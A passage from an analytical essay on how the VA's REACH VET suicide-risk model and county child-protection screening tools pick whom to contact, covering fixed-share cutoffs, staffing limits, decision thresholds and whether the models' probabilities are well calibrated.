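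Even if the programme reduced deaths, the effect would be hard to detect. At a rate of one suicide per 2,000 people a month, about 40 people on the list die by suicide each year. Preventing a quarter of those deaths would save about ten lives a year, compared with more than 2,400 annual suicides among VA patients. The programme could save more if its benefits last longer than a month. But better outreach to the 0.1% of patients on the list can't help the many who die without ever appearing on it.

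The VA has since developed REACH VET 2.0, a new version of the model, using data on more than 7 million veterans and 650 predictors, according to *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients*. The programme has drawn criticism over its treatment of women, but a funding law passed in late 2025 encourages the VA to keep using predictive models for suicide prevention, as *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) reports.

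### Selecting a fixed share

A rule that selects the top 0.1% or 5% will always select someone. If every veteran's risk of suicide halved, the VA's list would be just as long. This is more troubling in child protection, because some families would be in a county's top 5%, and might come under suspicion, however safe its children became.

Ventiles with fixed cut points partly avoid this problem, since a quiet week may bring no scores of 20. But the scores change only when the model's inputs change. If better local services made removals rarer while families' records stayed the same, just as many children would score 20. And if the county updated its cut points using recent reports, 5% of children in the new reference group would score 20 by definition.

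The usual reply is that capacity is limited and somebody has to come first. Government Executive (2025) reports an official's view that REACH VET helped the VA decide where to focus. The child-protection studies also suggest that staffing determines how many families an agency investigates, whether or not it has a ranking. Allegheny investigated about 45% of reports before and after it introduced its tool, which De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute to the agency investigating as many as its resources allow. Colorado's rate did not change either. Without the score, workers in both counties would have investigated the same share of reports but chosen them some other way.

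Limited capacity can also justify separate local lists. The VA takes the top 0.1% at each of 141 facilities, as McCarthy and colleagues describe, instead of the top 0.1% nationally, so each facility's workload is proportional to its number of patients. But a patient who narrowly misses the list at a facility with many high-risk patients may be in more danger than someone on the list elsewhere. A national list would avoid this only if the VA could move staff to where the high-risk patients are.

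The capacity argument is strongest when selection brings help and does little harm. Vaithianathan and colleagues think offering Hello Baby's services to a family that doesn't need them is unlikely to hurt that family, although it may use a place another family needed. REACH VET's selection of people at low absolute risk can be defended similarly. By the earlier threshold formula, contacting someone with a 0.05% risk is worthwhile if failing to contact a person who will die is at least 1,999 times as bad as a needless contact. If contact prevents only one suicide in ten, a death would have to be about 20,000 times as bad as a needless contact. Many people would accept that ratio for a phone call and a review of care.

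A child abuse investigation can be intrusive and frightening even when it finds nothing, and an office with enough staff to investigate 30 families in a week may not have 30 families that need investigating. The office could work down its ranking until it runs out of time or the estimated probability falls below a set minimum. If only 18 reports were above that minimum, it would stop at 18, whereas a rule based only on rank would send investigators to 12 more families.

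A minimum probability is useful only if the probabilities are roughly right, and those on the Colorado screen may have been too high. Children with scores of 16 to 20 made up 28% of the trial. If each had more than a 14% chance of removal within two years, the county should eventually have removed at least 4% of all children in the trial. It removed 2% during the trial, partly because the trial lasted only 17 months and many children entered it late. But the model was trained on reports made between 2010 and 2014, so the county would need to check its probabilities against recent removals before using them to decide where investigations should stop.
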